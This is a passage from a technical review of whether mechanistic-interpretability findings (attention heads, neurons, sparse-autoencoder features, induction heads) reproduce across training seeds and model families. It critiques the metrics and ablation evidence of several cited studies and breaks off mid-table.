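Best-match scores also rise with the number of candidates, because they are maxima. Suppose the similarities between unrelated heads were spread evenly between 0 and 1. A randomly chosen candidate would score 0.50 on average, the best of 8 would score 0.89, and the best of 64 would score 0.98. Searching all 64 heads of an eight-layer model instead of the 8 in one layer would therefore raise the score even if no head had a true counterpart. One-to-one assignment also selects the most favourable pairing, so its scores need to be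 compared with the level expected by chance.

### Comparing whole layers

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) avoids the search for partners by comparing whole layers. The researcher runs both models on the same inputs and, for each model, builds a table of how similar the layer's activations are for every pair of inputs. After centering the tables, CKA measures how well they agree:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

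Here $K_{ij}$ is the centered similarity of inputs $i$ and $j$ in one model, and $L_{ij}$ is the same for the other. Reordering the neurons or rotating the whole activation space doesn't change either matrix.

CKA cannot show whether individual components recur, because rotating a model's representation does not change the score. Suppose one neuron responds to commas and another to dates, and their responses are uncorrelated and equally variable. In a second model, one neuron responds to the sum of these two signals and the other to their difference, both scaled to the original size. The second pair is a rotation of the first, so CKA is 1. But no neuron in the second model has a correlation above 0.71 with either original neuron, so a researcher looking for a comma neuron there would not find one.

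### Attention heads across 1,210 training runs

Bali and colleagues made the broadest of these comparisons for attention heads, in a paper on the ICML 2026 programme. They trained 1,210 small GPT-style models in 26 configurations. Twenty-four of these combine 2, 4 or 8 layers with 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without MLPs, and with one of two optimizers. They trained each of these 50 times. The other two configurations are the size of GPT-2 small and differ in optimizer, and they trained each of those five times. The figures here come from the February 2026 preprint.

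Their stability score compares attention patterns, because these describe the same tokens in every model. It has four steps:

1. For one prompt, take the table of attention weights from a head in the chosen reference model and from a head in another training run. Write each table as a single list of numbers and calculate the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if they are proportional and 0 if they never put weight on the same entries.
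2. Average this similarity over 100 prompts.
3. Repeat the calculation for every head in the same layer of the other model and keep the highest average.
4. Average these highest values over all the other training runs.

In one formula, the stability of head $h$ in reference model $m$ is

$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n\neq m}\;\max_{j}\;\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\cos\big(A^m_h(p),\,A^n_j(p)\big)$$

where $N$ is the number of training runs, $P$ the set of prompts, and $A$ a head's attention table. The maximum over $j$ makes the order of the heads irrelevant. Bali and colleagues argue that this removes the need for Hungarian matching, but several heads can still claim the same partner.

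In an eight-layer model with eight heads per layer, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again towards the last layer. The gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models, and in the 8- and 12-layer models the least stable layer was 40–80% of the way through. Searching all layers for matches raised scores slightly, which the researchers attribute to the larger number of candidates. The best match for most heads was still at the same depth, though heads in the middle layers more often matched a head in a neighbouring layer.

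The dip in the middle layers is hard to interpret because the score has no chance level. Bali and colleagues compared heads within a single model and found that heads in the same layer resemble each other most in early and late layers, where a head will therefore score well with almost any partner. A stability of 1.0 in the first layer might reflect how alike its heads are, rather than whether each one has its own counterpart in other runs. Subtracting from the score the average similarity of random pairs, with one head from each run, would help separate these explanations.

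Stability also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 words. Bali and colleagues attribute this to more varied interactions between tokens, but part of the drop may occur because even unrelated heads have similar attention patterns on short prompts. For example, one head might always attend to the previous token and another to the first token. At the first position, both can attend only to that position, and at the second position the previous token is the first token. They differ everywhere else, so in a text of $T$ tokens their cosine similarity is $2/T$, which is 0.40 for 5 tokens and 0.04 for 50.

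### Optimizers, the residual stream and importance

Half the configurations used the optimizer Adam, and the other half used AdamW, which also shrinks the weights a little at each training step. AdamW clearly raised head stability in all the models without MLPs and in the 8- and 12-layer models with them, but the gains were small in shallower models with MLPs. Prediction quality was nearly the same with either optimizer, so models that predict about equally well could still differ in how reproducible their heads are.

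Bali and colleagues tried AdamW because layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the correlation between query weight size and stability ranged from −0.84 to −0.03. The correlations of exactly 1 or −1 for two-layer models are uninformative, since any two points lie on a line. AdamW also reduced the size of the heads' outputs, which fits the idea that growing weights cause instability. But if it also shrinks the query weights, attention will usually become more even. Two heads with nearly even attention have similar patterns even if they do different things, so this could account for some of the gain in stability.

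The residual stream appeared more consistent across copies than the heads did in every configuration. This might explain how separately trained models make similar predictions even when their heads differ. However, the researchers measured the heads by cosine similarity and the residual stream by CKA, and a CKA of 0.9 does not necessarily indicate closer agreement than a cosine of 0.7. Also applying CKA to the heads' outputs would allow a more direct comparison.

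They also zeroed each head of the reference model in turn and measured how much its predictions worsened. Within each layer, they correlated this damage with the heads' stability. The correlations were small and noisy but became more negative in later layers, which suggests that unstable heads matter relatively more there. With eight heads per layer, a correlation must exceed about 0.7 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level. The claim that important heads are the hardest to reproduce is therefore tentative.

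### What similar attention patterns leave out

Two heads can attend to the same tokens but have opposite effects, as name-movers and negative name-movers do in GPT-2 small. Matching heads by their attention patterns could therefore pair a name-mover in one copy with a negative name-mover in another and produce a high stability score.

The choice of prompts can also hide differences between heads. An induction head attends to the first token when the current token has not occurred before, as an attention sink does. If only 5 of 50 tokens in a text have occurred before, an ideal induction head and an ideal attention sink differ at five positions, and their cosine similarity is 0.90. Bali and colleagues' prompts were short passages of varied, mostly ordinary text, so their score may not separate these two roles well. Prompts with many repetitions would separate them better.

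A low score is ambiguous because a component's counterpart may be in another layer. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* looked for previous-token heads in Pythia models trained from different seeds. The heads appeared at similar points in training but in different places. In the 14-million-parameter models, they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, so a search restricted to one layer would miss the counterpart in many pairs of these models.

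### Neurons that recur across seeds

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) included a chance level in their score for matching neurons. They used five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds at each of two sizes, and recorded every neuron's activation on 100 million tokens. For each neuron, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other four models of the same size.

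They then repeated the search after randomly rotating each layer of the other models. A rotated layer carries approximately the same information, but its units are arbitrary mixtures of neurons. The final score, called excess correlation, is the best match among real neurons minus the best match among these mixtures, averaged over the four models. Both terms are maxima over the same number of candidates, so a large pool raises both. A neuron whose best match averages 0.80 among real neurons and 0.25 among mixtures scores 0.55.

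Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) met this threshold. The share was similar in Pythia 160M but 4.2% in GPT-2 small. A neuron's closest match in another copy was usually at a similar depth. Many universal neurons had clear roles, such as responding to words that begin with a particular letter, to a comma just before the current token, or to medical text.

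The researchers acknowledge that there is no principled reason to set the cut-off at 0.5, and the choice strongly affects how many neurons count as universal. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, applied a similar measure to five GPT-2 small models from the same release, three quarters of the way through training. On average, 11.3% of neurons passed a cut-off of 0.4, 5.7% passed 0.5 and 2.4% passed 0.6. They compared the models in pairs instead of averaging the score over four partners, so their 5.7% is not the same quantity as the earlier 4.2%. They also found that more than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint, 100,000 training steps later.

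Their ablation result is more surprising. Zeroing all the universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, while zeroing all the others, about 95% of the total, reportedly changed them very little. If this is right, GPT-2 small hardly needs most of its neurons. Nandan and colleagues treat the result as evidence that universal neurons are central to the model, but they don't explain how so few neurons could be enough. The result needs an independent check before anyone relies on it.

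### Autoencoder features and the seed of the tool

For sparse autoencoders, researchers usually vary the autoencoder's seed and keep the language model fixed, so any disagreement comes from the autoencoders rather than the model. Features are also easier to compare, because two autoencoders trained at the same place in the same model share an activation space. Each feature writes along its own decoder direction in that space, so researchers can compare features by the cosine similarity of these directions, although the features still come in an arbitrary order.

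Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on one MLP of Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order. They matched features with the Hungarian algorithm twice, once using the decoder directions and once using the encoder directions, which determine when a feature becomes active. A feature counted as shared if both runs matched it to the same feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared, and 30% were shared in a larger pair of autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B.

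About 35% of the features in each of nine autoencoders for the Pythia model had no match in the other eight. Many of these unmatched features were still easy to interpret. One, for example, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A clear description of a feature is therefore weak evidence that training another autoencoder would produce the same feature.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) confirmed this dependence on the seed in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They used 96 autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2 that differed only in their initial weights. For each feature, they calculated the share of the other 95 autoencoders that contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the feature's own. The average was about 75%. This is much higher than 42%, but the criterion is looser because it ignores the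 encoder and lets several features share a partner, and the model and layer are different. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both a loose count of this kind and Paulo and Belrose's strict one, which makes it easier to compare results between papers.

The matching algorithm made little difference. When Gerasimov and colleagues replaced best-match search with Hungarian assignment, the two sets of matched features had a Jaccard index of 0.978. Paulo and Belrose also found nearly the same share of shared features with either method. In these large dictionaries, two features rarely have the same nearest neighbour, so both methods produce mostly the same pairs. This may not hold for attention heads, which Bali and colleagues found to be similar to one another in early and late layers.

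How often features recurred depended heavily on the type of autoencoder. In the table, a feature is stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. TopK autoencoders keep only a fixed number of the strongest features for each token. Explained variance measures how well the autoencoder reconstructs the activations, where 1 is perfect.

| Autoencoder | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
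|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The most stable type reconstructed the activations least accurately. Longer training reduced the unstable share in TopK autoencoders, but the share levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens.

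Removing the unstable features also harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Together, the unstable features occupied a similar region of the activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the autoencoders find the same region but divide it differently, much as one can describe a plane with many different pairs of axes.

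They tested this explanation on artificial data built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Different autoencoders almost always recovered the other 80, but a feature from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The mechanism can therefore produce instability, but it may not account for every unstable feature in GPT-2.

Autoencoders trained on a GPT-2 with random weights served as a control. Very few of their features were stable across seeds, even though automatically generated explanations could still score well. Comparing seeds therefore exposed a failure that explanation scores alone would not have revealed.

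### Whether matched features do the same thing

Two features can have the same decoder direction and still never be active on the same token. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026, preprint) proves that either similarity of direction or similarity of activation can be 1 while the other is 0, even when both autoencoders reconstruct the activations perfectly.

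One-to-one matching has trouble when one autoencoder splits a feature that another keeps whole. Suvorikova and colleagues also address this problem, using optimal transport, which lets a feature divide its weight among several matches. Suppose a feature for legal citations in one autoencoder corresponds to two features in another, one for US cases and one for all others. If activation energy (the average squared activation) divides 64% to 36% between them, their activation similarities to the original are the square roots of these shares, 0.8 and 0.6. One-to-one assignment can match the original with only one of them and has to match the other with an unrelated feature. Optimal transport assigns 64% of the original's weight to one and 36% to the other. In a full dictionary, the shares are harder to interpret because other features may also be matched to the same two, and the result still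 depends on which similarity measure the researcher chose.

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026), a single-author preprint on image models, tested whether removing matched features had similar effects. Li removed each feature and its partner separately at one layer and compared the resulting changes in the model's final output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the changes was at most 25% of the squared size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and autoencoder size. No pair passed when Li shuffled the partners among trained features, or when the second autoencoder had random decoder directions.

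Li's analysis also shows why a cosine of 0.7 is a lenient standard. At the layer where the removal takes place, the relative error between two features' contributions is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here $c$ is the cosine of the decoder directions, $\rho$ measures how closely the two features' activations agree across tokens, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. Even if the activations match perfectly, so that $\rho$ and $r$ are both 1, a cosine of 0.7 gives an error of 0.6, more than twice the tolerance of 0.25. Li predicted that a pair would pass if its decoder cosine was at least 0.96 and its encoder cosine was at least 0.71, thresholds chosen on a separate set of autoencoders. This rule was wrong for at most 3.4% of pairs in each of the three main settings.

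The percentages may differ for language models, but researchers could test matched attention heads in a similar way. Two models with the same vocabulary assign logits to the same tokens, so researchers can ablate a head in one model and the matched head in the other, then check whether the same predictions change.

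## Repeating the identification on each training seed

A researcher can also test a method on several training seeds without matching components across them. The researcher reruns the whole method on the model from each seed and ablates the components it identifies there. The method succeeds if, in each model, ablating those components does more damage than ablating matched control heads.

### Six training runs of one small model

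Xu ran this test on a model with 51 million parameters, trained six times with different random seeds. The model has eight layers, numbered 0 to 7, with 16 heads each, or 128 heads in total. The training text was TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, with examples of a retrieval task mixed in. Each example contains a secret code word, then filler text, then a request for the word. There are 512 possible code words.

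Xu ranked the heads by the spread of their participation ratios at the position where the answer is due. In the run with seed 42, four heads in layer 0 had spreads between 19.9 and 22.8. The next head had a spread of 12.0, and all the others were below 10.

According to Xu, the four ratios rose because each of these heads first attended to the same default position in every example and later to the code word, so its output came to vary with the word. The attention weights fit this explanation. At step 4,000, each of the four heads put between 14% and 27% of its attention on the code word, while no other head in layer 0 put more than about 6% there.

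The spread picked out a different set of heads in each run:

| Training seed | Heads (layer.head) |
|---|---|
| 42 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.14, 0.15 |
| 123 | 5.5, 6.5, 6.11, 7.2, 7.4, 7.13 |
| 149 | 6.2, 6.5, 6.6, 6.7, 7.13 |
| 256 | 5.10, 6.2, 6.4, 7.6, 7.13 |
| 271 | 6.1, 6.10, 7.9, 7.15 |
| 314 | 5.7, 5.14, 5.15, 7.0, 7.5 |

The lists overlap no more than chance would produce, as expected if head numbers are arbitrary, although some heads appear on more than one list and head 7.13 appears on three. The five runs with heads in layers 5 to 7 form ten pairs, which share five heads in total. If each run had kept the same number of heads in each layer but with random head numbers, the expected total would be 5.1. The difference in layers is more informative, because seed 42 is the only run whose chosen heads are all at the start of the model.

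That difference may not come from the seed alone. Xu says the six runs had identical hyperparameters, but mentions one optimizer setting specifically for seed 42 without saying whether the other runs used it.

In seed 42 at step 4,000, removing the four chosen heads cut accuracy from 84.3% to 15.1%, close to the 12.9% that remained after Xu removed all 16 heads in the layer. Removing four control heads from the same layer left accuracy at 84.7%. On ordinary text, removing the control heads did nearly as much harm as removing the chosen heads, raising the loss from 1.71 to 1.80, compared with 1.82. General damage to the model therefore doesn't explain the chosen heads' effect on retrieval.

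Some of the baseline accuracies in the preprint conflict. Accuracy at step 800 is 50% in Xu's description of the training run but 98.2% in the ablation results. At step 4,000 it is about 96% in a figure caption and 84.3% in the table. The drop after ablation is so large that these discrepancies don't change the conclusion for seed 42, but they would matter for smaller effects.

### Removing one seed's heads from another seed's model

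Xu also removed the heads chosen on seed 42 from the seed-271 model, and the other way round. The table shows the remaining accuracy. A dash means Xu gives no result.

| Heads removed | Seed 42, step 4,000 | Seed 271, step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 52.6% |
| The four chosen on seed 42 (layer 0) | 15.1% | 25.1% |
| The four chosen on seed 271 (layers 6 and 7) | 83.8% | 27.3% |
| Random heads in layers 6 and 7 | 84.4% | 51.8% |
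| Control heads in layer 0 | 84.7% | – |
| All 32 heads in layers 6 and 7 | 82.6% | – |

Removing the heads chosen on seed 271 from the seed-42 model has almost no effect. But removing seed 42's heads from the seed-271 model does slightly more damage than removing that model's own heads. The second result contradicts the caption of Xu's summary figure, which covers all six runs and describes a clean diagonal, where removing a run's own heads lowers its accuracy and removing another run's heads has no effect.

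Xu acknowledges the asymmetry and concludes that both models use the same four heads in layer 0, while seed 271 also uses heads in layers 6 and 7. That would be a remarkable coincidence, because there are 1,820 ways to choose four heads out of 16, and nothing in the architecture would lead two models with different initial weights to use the same four.

Another possibility is that removing almost any four heads from layer 0 damages the seed-271 model, as ablations in the first layers often do. Xu's control for this model can't rule this out, since it removes heads only from layers 6 and 7. Removing random heads from layer 0 did no harm on seed 42, but the two models may not be equally robust. It would help to remove several random sets of four heads from layer 0 of the seed-271 model, and to measure whether heads 0.3, 0.6, 0.14 and 0.15 attend to the code word in that model, a measurement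 Xu reports for layer 0 of seed 42.

If the four heads in layer 0 retrieve the code word on seed 271, the spectral score missed a large part of that model's circuit, because it selected no heads in layer 0. If removing those four heads instead damages the model generally, the score may have found the right heads. Removing the heads it selected left accuracy at 27.3%, compared with 51.8% after removing random heads in the same layers. About half of the model's accuracy still survived, so Xu's statement that removing the selected heads consistently brings accuracy close to full destruction doesn't hold for this run.

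The comparison also mixes stages of training, since the seed-271 model had learned only about half of the task at step 2,000. Xu also concludes from these two runs that a circuit spread over more layers generalizes better. On harder examples, with longer gaps and distracting tokens, accuracy reached 66% for seed 271 and 33% for seed 42. But within the seed-42 run, accuracy on such examples was 93.9% at step 800 and 22.1% at step 4,000. Accuracy differed more between these two checkpoints than between the two runs, so the difference between runs is weak evidence for Xu's conclusion.

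### How many heads to select

In Xu's six-seed test, the rule for selecting heads from their spreads differs between seeds, even if the calculation of the spread is the same. Xu presents the test as showing that the same calculation finds each seed's own heads without labels, but no single cut-off selects the chosen heads on every seed. On seed 42, a cut-off has to be above 12.0 to select only the four chosen heads. On seeds 149 and 271, the chosen heads have spreads of only 9 to 11, so that cut-off would select none of them. Selecting a fixed number of heads doesn't work either, because the number chosen varies from four to six.

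Perhaps Xu looked for a gap in the values of each run. That may be reasonable for exploring one model, but it makes the test hard to repeat. Someone with a seventh run would have to decide where to end the list, and that decision could determine whether the ablation succeeds.

Choosing the time window also uses some information about the task. On seed 42, Xu measured the spread between steps 200 and 1,000, when the model learned to retrieve the code word. Finding this window requires checking the model's answers, even though scoring the heads does not.

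The six-seed result relies on the spread, so it doesn't directly support the sum over training that Xu uses for GPT-2 124M and the Pythia models. Each of those models is a single training run, and Xu leaves open whether the spectral score would find the right heads in retrained copies. Xu offers the supposedly constant share of specialised heads as circumstantial evidence of some kind of stability, but that share depends heavily on the choice of $k$.

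### A public collection of seeds

PolyPythias makes this open question testable because it has ten training runs at each of five Pythia sizes up to 410 million parameters. The runs include checkpoints from throughout training, which the spectral score requires. Xu has already ranked the heads of the original Pythia 160M and 410M, so a researcher could apply the same procedure to the other nine runs at each size.

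Several groups have used these runs for other comparisons. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), for example, compares internal representations across the nine extra copies of Pythia 70M. It also gives a reason to test heads by ablation on every seed. In a separate two-layer transformer, it identifies two heads whose removal changes the loss by less than 0.0001, although their weights are about as large as those of heads the model uses. The weights of such unused heads differ between seeds because training doesn't push them towards any particular function. These heads can therefore make two models look quite different while barely affecting what either one predicts.

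### Five ways in which components can correspond

If a method finds a head in each of two models, a researcher still has to say in what sense the heads are the same. Sean Trott addresses this in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, a 2025 workshop paper. It borrows an idea from neuroscience, where researchers compare cells in different brains by their function, gene expression, connections and so on. Trott proposes five kinds of correspondence for components of language models:

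| Correspondence | What two components share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | what they do in the model | removing either one causes similar errors |
| Developmental | when they form | both appear after about 2 billion tokens |
| Positional | where they are | both are halfway through the layers |
| Relational | how they interact with other components | both supply information to an induction head |
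| Configurational | their geometry | both occupy a similar region of weight space |

Trott considers functional correspondence the minimum for saying that two components do the same thing. The other kinds can strengthen the case or show how the models differ. There is evidence for the first four kinds in induction heads, but Trott knows of no study that has tested the fifth (*Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*).

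Trott argues that automated methods would not make such comparisons unnecessary, because researchers who analysed every new model from scratch would still need a theory to make sense of the results. Analysing each model separately is also safe only if the method is reliable on every one, and establishing that requires testing it on models that its designers did not tune it for.

### Previous-token heads in 36 models

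Trott tested developmental and positional correspondence on 36 models, nine seeds each of Pythia 14M, 70M, 160M and 410M. Trott scored each head by its average attention from each token to the previous one, using ten English stories of about 1,000 words each, and then tracked the highest head score in each model over 16 checkpoints.

Strong attention to the previous token appeared at around 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, in all four model sizes. The curves of two seeds of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for models of different sizes. Larger models developed this attention slightly earlier and faster, and reached higher values.

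If one seed's score were zero at the first 11 checkpoints and then jumped to a constant value for the last five, and another seed's score jumped one checkpoint later, their correlation would be 0.86. The observed correlation of 0.99 therefore suggests that most seeds changed between the same two checkpoints. But these checkpoints are far apart, at steps 512 and 1,000, so heads that formed at steps 600 and 950 would appear to have formed at the same time.

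The heads' positions agreed less well across seeds and model sizes. They also depended on how Trott defined the score. Dividing a head's attention to the previous token by its attention to the current one changed the position results but left the timing results essentially the same. A claim that previous-token heads tend to form in certain layers may therefore be true under one definition but not another.

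The sharp rise during training shows that something real developed in each model. But Trott ran no ablations and left functional correspondence to future work.

### Word meanings in nine copies of Pythia 14M

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, repeated a more specific identification on nine seeds. They looked for heads that help a model interpret ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They tested how well differences between the model's representations of the word in the two sentences predicted human judgments of how related the meanings were. They then looked for heads whose attention to the modifier rose as these predictions improved.

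In the original Pythia 14M, this procedure found heads 3.1 and 3.2. Rivière and Trott tested them by setting their query and key weights to zero, which removes a head's selective attention but still lets it write to the residual stream. This harmed the predictions more than zeroing the same weights in two other heads in layer 3.

They then repeated the identification on the nine additional seeds, using all 154 checkpoints of each. The predictions improved sharply at similar checkpoints in every run, and attention to the modifier changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that attended most to the modifier was in layer 3 in about half of the runs and in layer 4 in the rest. They did not repeat the ablations on these seeds, so the causal evidence comes only from the original model.

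This result also may not be independent of Trott's finding, because the layer-3 and layer-4 heads may be the same previous-token heads that Trott had found in those layers of the same models. In the sentences that Rivière and Trott used for the seeds, the modifier comes directly before the noun, so a previous-token head attends from the noun to the modifier regardless of its meaning. They checked for this in the original model by inserting words between the two, as in "friendly sort of lamb". Head 3.1 still attended to the modifier, but head 3.2 mostly attended to the word just before the noun. Rivière and Trott did not run this check on the other seeds.

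It is also unclear whether data order differs between seeds. Rivière and Trott say that all the seeds received identical batches in the same order, but PolyPythias includes separate runs meant to vary only the initial weights, which suggests that the ordinary seeds vary both the weights and the data order. If the order is the same, heads might form at the same step in every run partly because the same text arrives at that step.

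### When induction heads appear

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, studied timing under more controlled conditions. They trained models on a billion tokens each and tracked the highest prefix-matching score of any head. To locate the moment when induction heads appear, they fitted a series of straight lines to this curve and took the first bend. Across many runs, two training settings predicted the moment well:

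$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

Here $U$ is the number of training updates before induction heads appear, $B$ the number of sequences per update and $C$ the length of each sequence in tokens. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With 512 sequences of that length, it gives about 780 updates but 407 million tokens. The predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986. Model size made no significant difference, whereas Trott found that previous-token heads formed slightly earlier in larger models.

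Most of these results come from one training seed. To check them, Aoyama and colleagues trained models with two more seeds for each of six combinations of batch size and sequence length. The moment of emergence varied little among the three seeds, and the formula predicted it well for all three.

The experiment shows that induction heads form at a reproducible time in these models, but it doesn't compare which heads form or how many. The highest score in a model can rise at the same step in two runs even if the heads responsible have different indices or are in different layers. A researcher who repeats an identification on a new seed can use the timing as a check, since an induction head that seems to form far from the predicted time deserves a closer look. This check requires early checkpoints, which few developers release. The first public checkpoint of the OLMo models comes after about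 4 billion tokens, when induction heads have probably already formed.

### Continued training keeps the same heads

Xu's change of training data in the 124-million-parameter model tested whether existing heads persist, not whether circuits recur in separate training runs. Five induction heads (7.4, 8.5, 8.6, 8.8 and 8.10) survived the change, and their selectivity stayed roughly constant as training moved from one collection of web text, FineWeb, to another, OpenWebText. First-token heads made up 20.1% of all heads in the model both before and after.

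This shows that the heads kept their roles, not that a separate training run would reproduce them, because they already had those roles when the second stage began. The Jaccard index between the two stages of this model is 1, but it averages 0.04 over the 15 pairs of runs in the six-seed test. A method that identified every head correctly could produce both values.

The experiment is limited even as a test of persistence. Xu notes that switching to code or other languages might have a larger effect. The amount of further training is also unclear. Xu puts it at about 0.5 billion tokens, but the continued run's 8,000 steps would cover about 4.5 billion if the first 17,600 steps covered roughly 10 billion and the batch size stayed the same.

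## Repeating the identification on other model families

Model families can differ in tokenizer, architecture, training text, number of heads and share of attention sinks, as well as in training seed. A second family is therefore a harder test for a method than a second seed, but a failure is also harder to explain. Most studies have only one trained model from each family, so what looks like a difference between families may be an ordinary difference between training seeds.

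### Three models with about a billion active parameters

Two of Xu's preprints test the same three models. Pythia 1B comes from the research group EleutherAI, and OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B come from the Allen Institute for AI. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains 64 blocks of neurons (experts) and uses eight of them for each token, so only about one billion of the model's seven billion parameters are active per token. The other two are dense, meaning they use all their parameters for every token.

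| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | dense | dense | mixture of experts |
| Training text | the Pile | "DCLM-aligned" | DCLM |
| Attention heads | 128 | 256 | 256 |
| First-token heads | 53.9% | 78.1% | 68.0% |

The Pile and DCLM are large public text collections. Xu concludes that training on DCLM raises the share of first-token heads by about 20 percentage points and that the mixture-of-experts design lowers it by about 10. But Pythia and OLMo also differ in architecture and tokenizer, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the data. OLMo and OLMoE are a closer match, but each was trained only once, so chance could account for some of the gap.

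Xu also gives a share of 58.1% for Pythia 410M, although the first preprint lists that model among those with at least 70%. If the lower figure is right, the known minimum for heads that fit one of the six patterns falls from 82% to about 70%. The 81% precision among the model's 80 top-ranked heads could then be somewhat better than chance.

### Making the prompts comparable

Tokenizers can split the same word differently. If a name is one token in one model family and two in another, the models have to predict different first tokens, and the position that a head should attend to also shifts. For the study of four tasks, Xu therefore used only words that are single tokens in all three tokenizers, including 42 names and 30 cities. Xu also had to exclude years beginning with 19 because all three tokenizers merge their digits. The models received the same tokens in the same positions, but the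 results cover only short, rigid sentences made of common words.

The induction prompts are less closely matched. Xu filled them with random tokens numbered between 100 and 9,999 in each model's vocabulary, but the same number stands for different text when two tokenizers number their vocabularies differently. This may matter little, since an ideal induction head would copy any token, but the models' accuracies on these prompts are not strictly comparable as measures of induction ability.

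### Induction heads in the three models

Xu ablated every head with an induction selectivity of at least 50×. The table gives the number of correct answers on 2,000 prompts. The control is a single matched-random draw.

| Model | Heads above 50× | No ablation | Those heads ablated | Random heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.4, 7.0, 7.1 | 81 | 5 | 88 |
| OLMo 1B | 2.11, 4.12, 12.8 | 20 | 1 | 44 |
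| OLMoE 1B-7B | 5.10, 7.0, 9.8, 12.14 | 96 | 0 | 26 |

The same rule found a few heads in each model, and ablating them removed nearly all the correct answers. Xu concludes that a small induction circuit is causally necessary in all three. The evidence is weaker for OLMo, which could hardly do the task even before ablation. Its accuracy fell from 1.00%, or 20 of 2,000 prompts, to 0.05%. The average logit of the correct token would be more informative. Xu lists this measure in the methods but reports only accuracy for this test.

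OLMoE starts with more correct answers, but its control is the weakest of the three. Ablating four random heads eliminated 70 of its 96 correct answers, so the chosen heads did only 1.4 times as much damage. Xu suggests that the layers involved contain many other heads that contribute to induction. The later control draws fit this explanation. They were matched to a wider set, all heads above 10×, and so excluded every head with even moderate induction selectivity. All nine left OLMoE with at least 77 correct answers. The damaging draw may have included heads with selectivities between 10× and 50×, although Xu doesn't list the heads in that draw. A single draw can also be far from typical, as the outlier among Pythia 1B's controls showed.

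The evidence for OLMoE is stronger because Xu also tested it on ordinary text, using OpenWebText passages in which the next token had appeared earlier. Ablating the four heads lowered accuracy 7.5 times as much as ablating random heads from the same layers, and it lowered the correct token's logit 13.5 times as much. Xu reports an effect in the same direction for Pythia 410M but no such test for Pythia 1B or OLMo 1B, so the only causal evidence for OLMo's induction heads is 19 lost answers.

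The screen for previous-token heads gave a similar pattern. Ablating the eight or nine heads above 100× left no correct induction answers in Pythia and OLMo, and six in OLMoE. This is the expected result if previous-token heads supply information to induction heads. But OLMo's strongest previous-token head is in layer 11, after two of the three induction heads, so it can't supply those two. The two sets of heads also overlap in OLMo and OLMoE, so the two ablations are not independent tests in those models.

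### How well the 50× cut-off transferred

To check the 50× cut-off, which came from Pythia 410M, Xu tried values from 2× to 100× on each of the three larger models. In Pythia 1B, ablating the three heads above 50× leaves five correct answers, ablating the six above 30× leaves one, and ablating the eleven above 10× leaves none. In OLMoE, four heads are above 50×, and lowering the cut-off to 30× adds no others. In OLMo, ablating the two heads above 100× leaves one correct answer, and lowering the cut-off to 50× adds a third head but does not lower the count further.

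By this measure, the cut-off transferred well, and a cut-off of 30× would have given practically the same result on all three models. But the measure is lenient because it only detects missing heads. A set padded with irrelevant heads would also bring accuracy to zero. Detecting irrelevant heads requires ablating the heads one at a time, or restoring them one at a time to see which ones bring back correct answers.

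Xu also takes the different curves as evidence that the models implement induction with different numbers of heads: two sharply specialized heads in OLMo, four in OLMoE and six or more in Pythia. This may be true, but the models started with different numbers of correct answers. Two heads were enough to remove 19 correct answers from OLMo, while three heads removed 76 of Pythia's 81. If OLMo had also started with 81, its weaker induction heads might have had a measurable effect too.

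### Four tasks that need several steps

In the June 2026 preprint, Xu applied the same procedure to four tasks more complicated than repeating a token. Each task has its own screen, which scores heads by how strongly they attend from the end of the prompt to the relevant information. Xu then ablated the five highest-scoring heads.

| Task | Example and correct continuation | Where the heads attend | Accuracy: Pythia, OLMo, OLMoE |
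|---|---|---|---|
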